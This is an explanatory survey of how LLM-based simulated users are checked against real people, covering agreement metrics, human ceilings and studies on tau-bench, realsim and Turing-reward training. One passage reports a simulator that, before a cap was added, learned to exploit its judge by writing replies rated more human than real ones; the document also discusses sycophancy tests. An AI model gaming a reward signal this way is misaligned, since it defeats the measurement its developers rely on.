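# How simulated users are validated against real people in AI development

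## What simulated users are and how agreement with people is measured

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person while developers test or train a system such as a chat assistant, a search engine or a shop's recommendations page. Real people are slow and costly to recruit. They also learn with practice, so a customer who has already returned shoes through an assistant won't struggle in the same way the second time. Testing an unfinished version on live customers may also put them off. A program can hold the same conversation with fifty versions of an assistant overnight, but the results may not hold for real customers.

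Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, describe the goal as an agent that reproduces whatever a particular user might do at each step of a given task on a given system. The agent takes in the task, the system, what its makers know about the user and the exchange so far, and returns the next action. In older simulators, that action usually came from a short menu (click or don't click, four stars or five). Most new ones run on large language models, which can write anything a user could write. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, call this a shift from prediction to generation. The shift made simulators harder to check, because a customer's next sentence, unlike a click, has no single correct version to compare against.

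### Four jobs and two purposes

In research on dialogue systems, the simulator writes the user's side of a conversation, as in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. In recommender research, the simulator picks items, rates them or reacts to suggestions. *SimRec* (2026), for example, trains a recommender on the feedback a simulated user gives when a suggestion doesn't fit what the user needs at that moment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers, the simulator labels outputs in place of paid workers, as in *AlpacaFarm* (2023). In human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use technology, the simulator answers a study's questions. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) put questions about security and privacy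 to language models and compared the results with earlier findings about whole populations.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that simulators in current benchmarks both write the user's messages and grade the assistant afterwards. A simulator can do one of these jobs well and the other badly, so each needs to be checked separately.

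Developers use simulators to produce scores or rankings for evaluating systems, and data or reward signals for training them. A system in training adapts to whatever quirks the simulator has, so a small, steady bias is more dangerous there than in a one-off test. *Sim4IA-Bench* (Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two uses have different requirements, and that researchers still have little shared understanding of what makes a simulator good.

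### What "valid" can mean

A shop might use simulated customers to test an assistant that handles returns and order changes. Someone may then ask whether those customers are a good substitute for real ones.

Agreement can be measured by comparing individual verdicts. For example, a real customer marks each chat "solved" or "not solved", and the simulator labels the same chat from its transcript. The simulator's label-level validity is how often the two labels match.

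The shop could instead have the simulator play the customer. Real customers forget their order number, type in fragments and lose patience. Behavioural fidelity is how closely the simulator acts like them, within one conversation or over many, and individual messages don't have to match.

The shop could instead test for downstream validity. If it is choosing which of five versions of the assistant to ship, downstream validity means that simulated customers lead it to the same choice as real ones would. If it trains the assistant on simulated chats, downstream validity means that the resulting assistant serves real customers as well as one trained on real chats.

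A simulator can do well on individual verdicts but badly at ranking versions, or the reverse, because the ranking also depends on whether its errors are random or systematic. If it gets 20% of the verdicts wrong at random, the errors mostly average out over a thousand chats per version, and it may still put the five versions in the right order. A simulator that gets only 5% wrong, but always in favour of long-winded replies, has far better label-level validity and may still wrongly rank the wordiest version first.

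Balog and Zhai's monograph lists four ways to validate a simulator:

- **Compare system performance.** Researchers run the same systems with real and with simulated users. Balog and Zhai treat this as the ultimate test, and add that where the aim is to compare systems, a matching order is enough.
- **Compare behaviour in bulk.** Researchers set statistics of simulated sessions against real ones, for example query length, clicks, number of turns or the rate of completed tasks.
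- **Ask people to judge the output.** Raters score messages for naturalness or usefulness, or read two transcripts and guess which one involved a human.
- **Run automated tests.** Researchers pick pairs of systems where they expect a particular winner and see whether the simulator finds it. An assistant cut off from the order database should do worse than an intact one, and a simulator that scores them alike has failed.

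The list leaves out item-by-item agreement, the usual check when simulators label data. I think the automated tests are also fairly easy to pass, like any test that compares a broken assistant with an intact one, because those two differ far more than the shop's five candidates differ from each other.

### Measuring agreement on single answers

Suppose the shop has 100 transcripts with customers' verdicts. The customer and the simulator both tick "solved" on 75 and both tick "not solved" on 5. Only the simulator ticks "solved" on 15, and only the customer does on 5. Percentage agreement is the number of matches divided by the number of items, which here is (75 + 5) / 100 = 80%.

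That sounds decent until one works out what guessing would earn. The customers ticked "solved" 80% of the time and the simulator 90%. Two parties with those habits who never read a transcript would still match on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of them. Cohen's kappa takes this out:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The shop's simulator has a kappa of (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23.

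Gaps of this size occur in real data. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges of other models' answers. On JudgeBench, whose labels mark which of two answers is objectively correct, GPT-4o matched 66.7% of the labels, and its kappa was 0.309. The gap can be larger when most cases have the same label. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) sorted failures of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by the stage at which they occurred, and the stages matched in 95.1% of cases. But kappa was only 0.29, because about 96% of all failures fell in one stage and chance alone would give 93.0% agreement.

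When nearly every label is the same, a few mismatches can make kappa low even though the two parties almost always agree. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside kappa, which seems like good practice.

### Measuring agreement on rankings

Suppose real customers rank the five versions A, B, C, D, E, best first, and simulated customers rank them A, C, B, E, D. Spearman's rank correlation, when there are no ties, is

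ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a version's two ranks and n is the number of versions. Four versions sit one place off, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8. Kendall's version counts pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Five versions make ten pairs, of which two are reversed, so τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Both measures run from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. They give different numbers for the same pair of rankings, so a ρ from one paper can't be compared directly with a τ from another.

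If the simulated customers instead ranked the versions B, A, C, E, D, both coefficients would stay the same, but the shop would ship the wrong assistant. Neither coefficient depends on whether a swap happens at the top or bottom of the list, or on how far apart the swapped versions' scores were. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a robotics paper, adds Pearson's correlation, which is calculated from the scores themselves and so takes their size into account.

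When only a few systems are ranked, chance can also have a large effect on the measured agreement. *AutoSim* (2026) compared a simulated searcher's ranking of twelve conversational search systems with the official ranking from NIST, the US standards agency. Agreement between the two, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.66, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 0.90, so the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

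### Measuring gaps in success rates and behaviour

A ranking can be right while every success rate is wrong. Calibration error measures the second problem. Researchers group tasks, usually by difficulty, and average the gap between the assistant's success rate with real users (h) and with simulated users (s), weighting each group by its share of tasks or conversations (w):

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

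Suppose half the shop's conversations are easy, a fifth are middling and the rest are hard. The assistant succeeds with 80%, 60% and 30% of real customers in those groups, and with 90%, 70% and 10% of simulated ones. The error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 percentage points. But the overall success rates are 61% and 62%, so comparing only the totals would make the simulator look excellent. The totals are close because the simulated success rate is too high on easy and middling conversations and too low on hard ones.

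In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to simulated customers and found an error of 15.1 points against participants in the United States. They used six difficulty levels, while Zhou's group used five and defined difficulty differently, so the two groups' figures are not quite on the same scale.

For behaviour, the usual approach is to compare how often simulated and real users do each thing. Suppose that after a mistake by the assistant, 50% of real customers repeat their request, 30% complain and 20% leave. Among simulated customers the shares are 80%, 15% and 5%. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

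TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

which gives ½ × (30 + 15 + 15) = 30 points, or 0.30. Put differently, 30% of the simulated customers would have to act differently for the two groups to match. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, put this distance on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is what a simulator would get by spreading its answers evenly over the options. In its simplest form their score is 100 × (1 − TVD / TVD of the even spread). An even three-way split lies only 0.17 from the real customers, so the shop's simulator scores −80. It would have done better by giving every reaction equal weight.

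For quantities such as session length, *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which grows with how far values have to move to make one distribution match the other, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. The toolkit also includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like total variation, compares the shares of each outcome.

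### The human ceiling

A raw score such as a kappa of 0.23 means little without the human ceiling, which is the level of agreement between people. If a second group of customers read the same 100 transcripts and matched the original verdicts with a kappa of 0.25, the simulator would be about as good as one more customer. If they reached 0.80, the simulator would be missing most of what people can see in those chats.

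Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, show how much the ceiling on agreement between models and people can vary. They took text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, coded 100 texts from each by hand, and gave the same texts and instructions to 13 language models. Models agreed more with people when people agreed more with each other, and clearer instructions raised both kinds of agreement. A low score may therefore reflect unclear instructions as much as a poor simulator.

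The ceiling also depends on whether the model is compared with one person or with the average of many. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses scores from 80 trained raters of second-language speech. A single rater's scores correlated at about 0.39 with another single rater's, but at 0.57 to 0.62 with the panel average, because averaging removes individual noise. A model that reaches 0.75 against the panel average has beaten a typical rater but is still well short of the theoretical maximum of 0.99. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore uses two ceilings, one for a typical individual and a stricter one for an ideal predictor of the average. A paper that scores its model against an average but uses person-to-person agreement as the ceiling makes the model look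 better than it is.

A simulated user's agreement with a person is sometimes best judged against how consistent that person is with themselves. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people both rated and ranked four chat models. The order implied by a participant's ratings matched their own ranking with an average τ of only 0.57. When GPT-4o role-played the same people, τ was 0.22, and it fell to 0.11 when GPT-4o also held the conversations itself. Both results are poor even compared with people's limited consistency, although the simulated rankings, pooled over everyone, gave the four models nearly the same relative standing as the human rankings did.

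Calibration error also needs a human baseline, which serves as a floor rather than a ceiling. The formula adds up absolute gaps, so chance differences between two groups of people push the error above zero. Zhou and colleagues had separate groups of people work through the same 165 tasks and found an error of 0.081 between them. With GPT-4o as the customer, the error was 0.096, only 0.015 higher than when one group of people was compared with another.

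### What researchers want from a simulator

Researchers disagree about which of these numbers matter. Some hold that a simulator must talk and react like real people, because an assistant tuned on unrealistic customers will be fitted to them instead of to real ones. Others would judge a simulator only by its intended use, and would accept stilted conversation if it ranks systems correctly. Recommender researchers want it to predict what people choose and, ideally, the result of a live experiment (an A/B test, which gives real users one of two versions at random); *SimTrace* (2026) cites simulated buyers built for running such tests offline. RLHF researchers usually want agreement with human annotators, while HCI researchers usually want simulated participants to reproduce the findings of studies with real ones. Researchers who take a more statistical approach expect the simulator to be wrong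 and collect some human answers to estimate and correct its error, although Nakamura and colleagues object that such methods commonly assume one true label for every item. The most sceptical view is that simulated people cannot substitute for real ones at all, whatever they score. Balog and Zhai argue, less sceptically, that simulation should narrow down the candidates and real users should test the ones that remain.

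## The view that a simulator must behave as people do

A test of an assistant covers only the inputs it includes. If the shop's simulated customers all give their order number in the first message, the shop doesn't learn how its assistant treats a customer who writes "need to return shoes" and deleted the confirmation email weeks ago. The assistant might succeed in 90% of simulated chats but far fewer real ones, and the shop couldn't tell from the simulated scores.

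Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, make this argument with two terms from the theory of testing. Concurrent validity roughly means downstream validity, and content validity roughly means behavioural fidelity. They argue that developers often check only concurrent validity, but simulated and real users can lead to similar results by coincidence. For example, simulated customers might be too forthcoming and also give up too quickly. These two errors could cancel out for this month's assistant, giving the right success rate, but not for next month's.

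Another argument for this view is that behaviour is easier to check than downstream validity. To check downstream validity, researchers need real people to use every system in the comparison, which is the expense that simulation was supposed to save. They can check behaviour with one collection of real conversations, before they know whether the simulator will rank assistants, train them or find bugs. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024) defines the objective of a simulator used for training as maximum similarity to real users' behaviour.

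This leaves open which behaviour to compare. Researchers have proposed answers for more than two decades, and each has left something out.

### Dialogue acts, scores and human judges

In the early 2000s, researchers mostly simulated callers to telephone services such as automated flight booking. Most of these simulators didn't write sentences. They produced dialogue acts, which are labels such as "provide departure city" or "answer no". Schatzmann, Georgila and Young (2005), in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained and tested three of them on 697 real travel-booking dialogues. They fed each simulator a real dialogue up to some point and compared its next turn with what the caller had done:

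precision = correctly predicted acts / all acts in the simulated turn

recall = correctly predicted acts / all acts in the real turn

Suppose a real customer replies with a name and a postcode, and the simulator produces a greeting, a name, a postcode and an order number. Two of the simulator's four items match the customer's, so precision is 50%. The simulator produced both of the customer's items, so recall is 100%. The best of the three simulators reached 40% precision and 33% recall on unseen dialogues.

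It is hard to say whether a low precision or recall score is bad, because these metrics count only what the real caller happened to do as correct. A caller who hears "Where are you leaving from?" might name a city, ask about hotels or say nothing, and all of these are lifelike. Pietquin and Hastie (2012), in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, point out that the metrics therefore penalise a simulator for producing anything new, although developers use simulators partly to get dialogues they don't already have.

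Schatzmann and colleagues also generated 150 dialogues with each simulator and compared their length, mix of dialogue acts and rate of completed bookings with those of real dialogues. The two better simulators completed flight bookings more often than real callers but took longer, perhaps because real callers hang up when progress is slow. A simulator can easily score well on such statistics without being realistic. For example, one that always hangs up after the average number of turns gets a perfect score for length even if it talks nonsense. Schatzmann and colleagues conceded that even matching every statistic they used would not guarantee a realistic dialogue.

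Williams (2007), in *A Method for Evaluating and Comparing User Simulations*, set realism aside because it was unclear how to turn it into a number. A simulator's job, on this account, is to predict how well a system will perform with its real users. The example was a voice dialler at AT&T, with 468 calls from people who wanted to reach a colleague. A call earned 20 points for reaching the right person, lost 20 for reaching the wrong one, and lost one for every turn the system took. Williams then compared the spread of scores in real and simulated calls, using a measure that also gave its name to a later journal article, *Evaluating user simulations with the Cramér–von Mises divergence* (2008):

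D = α √( Σ (F₀(xᵢ) − F₁(xᵢ))² )

Here xᵢ is the score of the i-th real call, F₀ and F₁ are the shares of real and simulated calls that scored lower than that (ties count half), and α scales the result to between 0 and 1. The divergence was 0.36 for simulated callers with endless patience and flawless speech recognition, and 0.067 for callers modelled on real habits, with realistic recognition errors. It was 0.098 for a separate set of real calls, so the better simulator was about as close to the test calls as other real people were. But Williams accepted that two sets of calls could have the same scores and still differ in length or in how often they succeeded. The method also needs real calls to the system under test, which the developer of a new system doesn't have.

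Another option is to have people rate the dialogues. Pietquin and Hastie describe a 2008 study in which Ai and Litman did this for dialogues between students and a tutor, then trained statistical models to predict the ratings from automatic measures. The models that predicted only the order of the ratings matched the judges well. However, judging takes a lot of time, and a model fitted to tutoring may not work for flight booking.

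Pietquin and Hastie checked 13 measures against eight properties that a good measure should have, and none had all eight. According to their table, five of the measures help to predict how a system will perform with real users, five others check whether simulated acts follow one another as they do in real dialogues, and none does both. Researchers who wanted lifelike conversations were already using different statistics from those who wanted correct predictions.

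### Real customers in τ-bench

The most detailed comparison of language-model simulators with people is the one by Zhou and colleagues, who used τ-bench because its simulated customer is a separate part that they could swap for a human. Each of the 165 tasks, set at an airline or an online shop, runs as follows:

1. A language model receives a written instruction saying who it is, what it wants and under what conditions, for example to return an air purifier.
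2. The agent under test receives the company's policies and tools for reading and changing its database. It doesn't see the customer's instruction.
3. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final state of the database with the expected one and gives the agent 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, an online panel, to play customers, then had 31 language models play the same customers from the same instructions. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. Three groups of participants each covered all the tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Each participant then filled in a survey about whether the task had succeeded, how efficient and human-like the agent was, and whether they would use it again.

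The User-Sim Index is the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100:

- Communication style includes message length, politeness and the share of messages with three words or fewer.
- Information pattern is about how much the customer reveals and how early.
- Clarification covers hedging, expressions of certainty, questions and doubts about what the agent says.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
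- Outcome calibration is 100 × (1 − calibration error).
- Evaluation is 100 × (1 − the average gap between the simulator's survey answers and people's).

For the first four, word lists and pattern-matching rules count each behaviour. If M is the simulator's figure and H the human one, the score for that behaviour is the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a coefficient of 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48. Very short messages made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives about 7. The coefficient depends only on the ratio of the two percentages. A simulator that complains in 1% of messages where people do so in 2% scores 67, the same as one that is polite in 40% where people are polite in 80%. Rare behaviours can therefore change the index considerably.

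Comparing one group of people with another gave a score of 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the worst scored 46.9. The table shows the human score and the scores of four of the simulators.

| | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Evaluation | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
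| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 73.9 | 0.339 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

The models scored lowest on style, where none got above 61. In the air purifier task, a participant answered a request for details with just a name and a postcode, couldn't identify the order when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, thanked the agent and finished in three. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent, which succeeded with 63.6% of real people and up to 77.8% of simulated ones. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found a related difference when 146 people planned trips,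 meals, gifts and courses of study with an assistant. People tended to work through the problem step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, except when choosing gifts.

The simulators were also poor graders. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than people did, but was slightly stricter about whether it had completed the task. τ-bench's database check did no better at matching people's opinions. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and judged a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement may be the customers' mistake, since a person who doesn't know the company's policies can't tell when the agent should have refused a refund.

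Better models were not reliably better simulators. Zhou and colleagues plotted the index against scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models' answers, and found a dependable upward trend only among OpenAI's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored below the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Developers train assistants to be clear, complete and courteous, which likely makes them worse at imitating customers, who often aren't.

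Telling the simulator to act more naturally didn't fix this either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages that hedged rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

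The human reference also has weaknesses. The participants were playing a part, and may have been more or less patient than real customers with a purchase to return. Williams had chosen the AT&T dialler to avoid this problem, because paid subjects don't suffer when a system fails them. GPT-5 screened the human conversations, partly for whether participants had played the customer naturally, and the study kept only those that passed, so the reference depends partly on a language model's judgement of human behaviour. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers considered acceptable. The error-reaction score counts frustrated words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

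### Comparing whole populations

A simulator can match the average behaviour of real users without behaving like any of them. If half of the shop's customers write three words and half write thirty, a simulator that always writes about sixteen has the right mean length, even though no customer writes messages of that length. Several newer methods therefore compare the full distribution of behaviour.

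Liu and colleagues built one called realsim. They collected about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots in 16 domains, from job applications to mental health, each with at least four user turns on a single task. A language model summarises what the user was trying to do, and the simulator then attempts the same task with a chatbot. Both sets of conversations get labels on eight dimensions:

| Level | Dimension | What it records |
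|---|---|---|
| Communicative function | Intent | What the user wants from each turn, such as facts or a draft |
| | Feedback | Praise, complaints, requests to try again |
| User state | Emotion | Joy, anger, sadness and so on, or none |
| | Identity | Facts about themselves that users reveal |
| | Knowledge | What the user seems to know and not know |
| Surface form | Length | Number of words and turns |
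| | Linguistics | Readability and range of vocabulary |
| | Error | Grammatical mistakes |

The researchers then measure the gap between real and simulated users, using total variation distance for categories such as intent and Wasserstein distance for counts such as the number of words. For knowledge, they measure how close the statements about real users are in meaning to those about simulated users.

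Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o mini, told only to be a human user, wrote 418, and GPT-5.2 with a persona made for the task wrote 2,102. Tailored personas made self-disclosure less realistic for every model tested. They increased GPT-5.2's distance from real users on identity from 58.0 to 91.5 points, presumably because a model given a life story in its instructions tends to repeat it. UserLM, which its developers trained to write the user's side of chats, was the most lifelike simulator on most dimensions. But its training data came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied some of the test conversations. Even UserLM missed differences between domains, such as real users expressing more sadness when writing songs than when naming brands.

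Realsim depends on a list of dimensions that someone drew up in advance. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, let the categories come out of the data to a greater extent. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and another 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described each user's behaviour under six headings, including how they made requests and how they gave background. A second model turned each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lay close together. A clustering algorithm then sorted all of them into 500 groups. If P(c) is the share of real users in group c, and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

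KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log( P(c) / Q(c) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of real users' behaviour and Q is the simulator's, is large when the simulator rarely shows behaviours that are common among real users. With P and Q swapped, it is large when the simulator often behaves in ways that real users seldom do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence reflects both kinds of error.

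Two sets of real users with similar coding goals had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.028, compared with 0.246 for the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For writing, the same model's divergence was 0.466, against a human baseline of 0.020. Mehri and colleagues checked that the groups were meaningful by showing 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another. The participants correctly picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time. When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users, because simulated and real users were talking about the same topics.

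These results differ from those on τ-bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most lifelike simulators here but had the fifth-lowest of 31 scores on the User-Sim Index. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, nearly tied with it on coding but came last on τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues attribute such models' poor results to trouble following complicated instructions, which matters less when the simulator only has to pursue a general goal. The two methods also measure different things. A simulator's fidelity seems to depend on the kind of conversation and the measure used, which makes it less likely that a simulator could be certified once for every purpose.

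### Training a simulator to pass for a person

Training might produce lifelike users where prompting doesn't. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, a 2026 benchmark, compared the two approaches on real mathematics tutoring sessions. The simulated students did poorly when prompted and much better when trained. The usual training signal is similarity to what the real person said next. This has the same flaw as precision and recall, because the person could have said many other things.

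Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, replaced it with a version of the Turing test. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on real users' replies. The model then wrote new replies, and a larger model saw each one next to the real reply, along with the user's earlier messages. This judge gave a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the generated reply is). The reward was

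r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

so a reply that the judge couldn't tell from the real one, with a score of 4, earned 0.5. The formula treats every score above 5 as a 5. Without that cap, the simulator had learned in early experiments to write replies that struck the judge as more human than the human's.

To see whether people agreed with the judge, Wang and colleagues asked 360 participants to pick the real reply from each pair, collecting 600 choices per simulator and dataset. On chat conversations, participants took the Turing-trained simulator for the human 57% of the time. The figure was 50% for a version trained on similarity and 49% for the model before training with either reward. On Reddit discussions, the figures were 50%, 52% and 41%, in the same order.

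A perfect imitation would score 50%, since participants could only guess, and the model already scored that on chat before the Turing reward was added. The researchers nevertheless treat 57% as the best result. At 57%, the model's replies must differ from real ones in some way that people find convincing, which the cap was meant to prevent. Because the test covers only one reply at a time, a simulator that always played the same believable customer could also pass every time without representing most of the shop's customers.

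### Reacting to what the assistant does

A simulator can complain as often as real users do and still complain at the wrong moments. This matters when developers compare two versions of an assistant, because the comparison depends on users responding differently to each version. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) tested this with WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Huang gave simulators the same conversations up to that point and compared their next messages with those of the real users.

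Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both situations. Huang's stance gap is the simulator's difference between the two situations minus the real users' difference. Here it is 0 − 12 = −12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −17 to −8. A simulator that pushed back more often than people by the same amount in both situations would have a gap of zero.

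As a simulated user, GPT-6 Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. After challenges, it pushed back 21% of the time when another model had judged the assistant correct and 49% when that model had judged it incorrect. For real users, the rates were 19% and 24%. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulator, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. This is a problem for tests of sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to give in to users, because such a simulated user applies pressure mainly when the assistant has made a mistake.

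Other simulators did better. GPT-6.1 Sol had a gap of −4 points, Claude Sonnet 5.5 +5 and Claude Opus 5.5 +8, though the Claude figures come from only 200 conversations. All three pushed back far more often than people overall, up to 50% of the time after a challenge. A simulator's sensitivity is therefore separate from how often it pushes back. Showing GPT-6 Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate closer to the human rate but didn't change its sensitivity.

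The size of the gap is uncertain. Language models did all the labelling, and the gap was near zero with one alternative judge. The main analysis also did not count messages such as "I meant something else" as pushback, though GPT-6 Luna often wrote them after challenges. About half of these messages were insistence phrased as clarification, and counting that half shrinks the gap to between −8 and −5 points. Pushback still depended on correctness under every definition of pushback that Huang tried.

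### Politeness and success in one number

The main objection to the User-Sim Index is that it weights its six parts equally. A simulator loses 1.7 points on the index if its success rates move another ten points away from the human ones, and the same amount if its communication style score, which depends partly on how often it says "please" and uses dashes, drops by ten. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the customer, the agent's success rates were off by 34 points on average, compared with 8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is no more than the difference between two groups of people. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo has the higher index, 62.1 to 60.3, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give a shop a much better estimate of how often its assistant succeeds.

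Zhou and colleagues reply that the index is a summary and cannot replace its parts. They ask benchmark builders to report behaviour, task outcomes and user ratings separately, and to have people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order. Separate reporting avoids the arbitrary weights, but the behavioural view loses some of its appeal. Researchers can still measure behaviour without knowing what a simulator is for, but they need to know its use to decide which of the six scores matters when choosing between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

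## The view that a simulator should be judged by its use

A shop tests assistants on simulated customers to learn which one to launch, how often it will succeed or how to improve it. If the simulated customers spell perfectly but the assistant handles misspelled messages just as well, the unrealistic spelling doesn't affect what the shop learns. But if they accept refunds of the wrong amount without complaint, the shop may launch an assistant that miscalculates refunds. Both would count as flaws in a behavioural comparison. Researchers who judge a simulator by its use therefore check its downstream validity, and care about realism only where it changes the result.

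Sun, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, ask only that a simulator's assessments correlate with people's and save some human effort, not that it reproduce human behaviour perfectly. Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, argue that judging simulators by their resemblance to recorded users is unfair to those made of hand-written rules, because other simulators learn that resemblance directly. Developers wrote the rules to train dialogue systems, so the fair comparison is between the systems that each simulator trains.

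Evaluation and training need separate tests, because a simulator can be good for one and bad for the other. Suppose the shop's simulated customers only ask about late parcels. They might rank five finished assistants correctly, if assistants that are good with parcels are also good with everything else, but an assistant trained on them would never learn to process a refund. Or suppose the simulated customers are far more difficult than real ones. Training against them might produce an excellent assistant, but the success rates would greatly underestimate how well it will do with the shop's real customers.

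### Right order and right size

An early formal definition of a good simulator for evaluation, by Zhang and Balog, concerned only the order of systems: if one assistant does better than another with real users, it must also do better with simulated ones. Bernard and Balog replaced this with a stricter demand:

|M(A, U) − M(A, U*)| ≤ ε

Here M(A, U) is the performance of assistant A with real users, for example the share of conversations in which the user reaches their goal. M(A, U*) is the same measure with simulated users, and ε is the largest error the developer accepts.

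In their example, two assistants have real scores of 0.1 and 0.2. One simulator estimates 0.05 and 0.8, and another estimates 0.15 and 0.25. Both rank the assistants correctly. But if the scores are success rates, a shop that relied on the first simulator would launch the second assistant expecting it to succeed with 80% of customers, when the real rate is 20%.

A simulator with small errors can also rank assistants in the wrong order. If two assistants succeed with 60% and 62% of real customers, and a simulator estimates 62% and 60%, each estimate is only two points off but the order is reversed. An error of at most ε guarantees the right order only when the real figures differ by more than 2ε, because one estimate may be too high by ε and the other too low by ε. With a tolerance of five points, a simulator may wrongly order any two assistants that are less than ten points apart.

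*AutoSim* describes a simulated searcher that ranked search systems much as the NIST judgements did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.91 on two newer sets of conversations. When a strong language model played the searcher, its messages averaged 37.5 words, against 12.8 for real users. The extra length didn't harm the ranking, which came from a separate step in which a model judged the passages that each system had retrieved.

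The wordiness did matter when the researchers used simulated queries to estimate how well search works. Their measure, nDCG, is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a system puts relevant passages near the top. Where real users' own queries found little, the prompted simulator overestimated the score by 0.136, and it found a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users found none. Instructing it to be brief cut the overestimate to 0.087. Further training on real users' messages cut it to 0.014, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A developer choosing between two search systems could have used the wordy simulator, but one deciding whether either system was good enough to launch needed the simulator trained on real users' messages.

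*DIAL* (2025), which presents a method for training more realistic simulators, had similarly predicted that realism should bring task success rates closer to those seen with real users rather than raise them. Only a comparison with real users could confirm this hypothesis.

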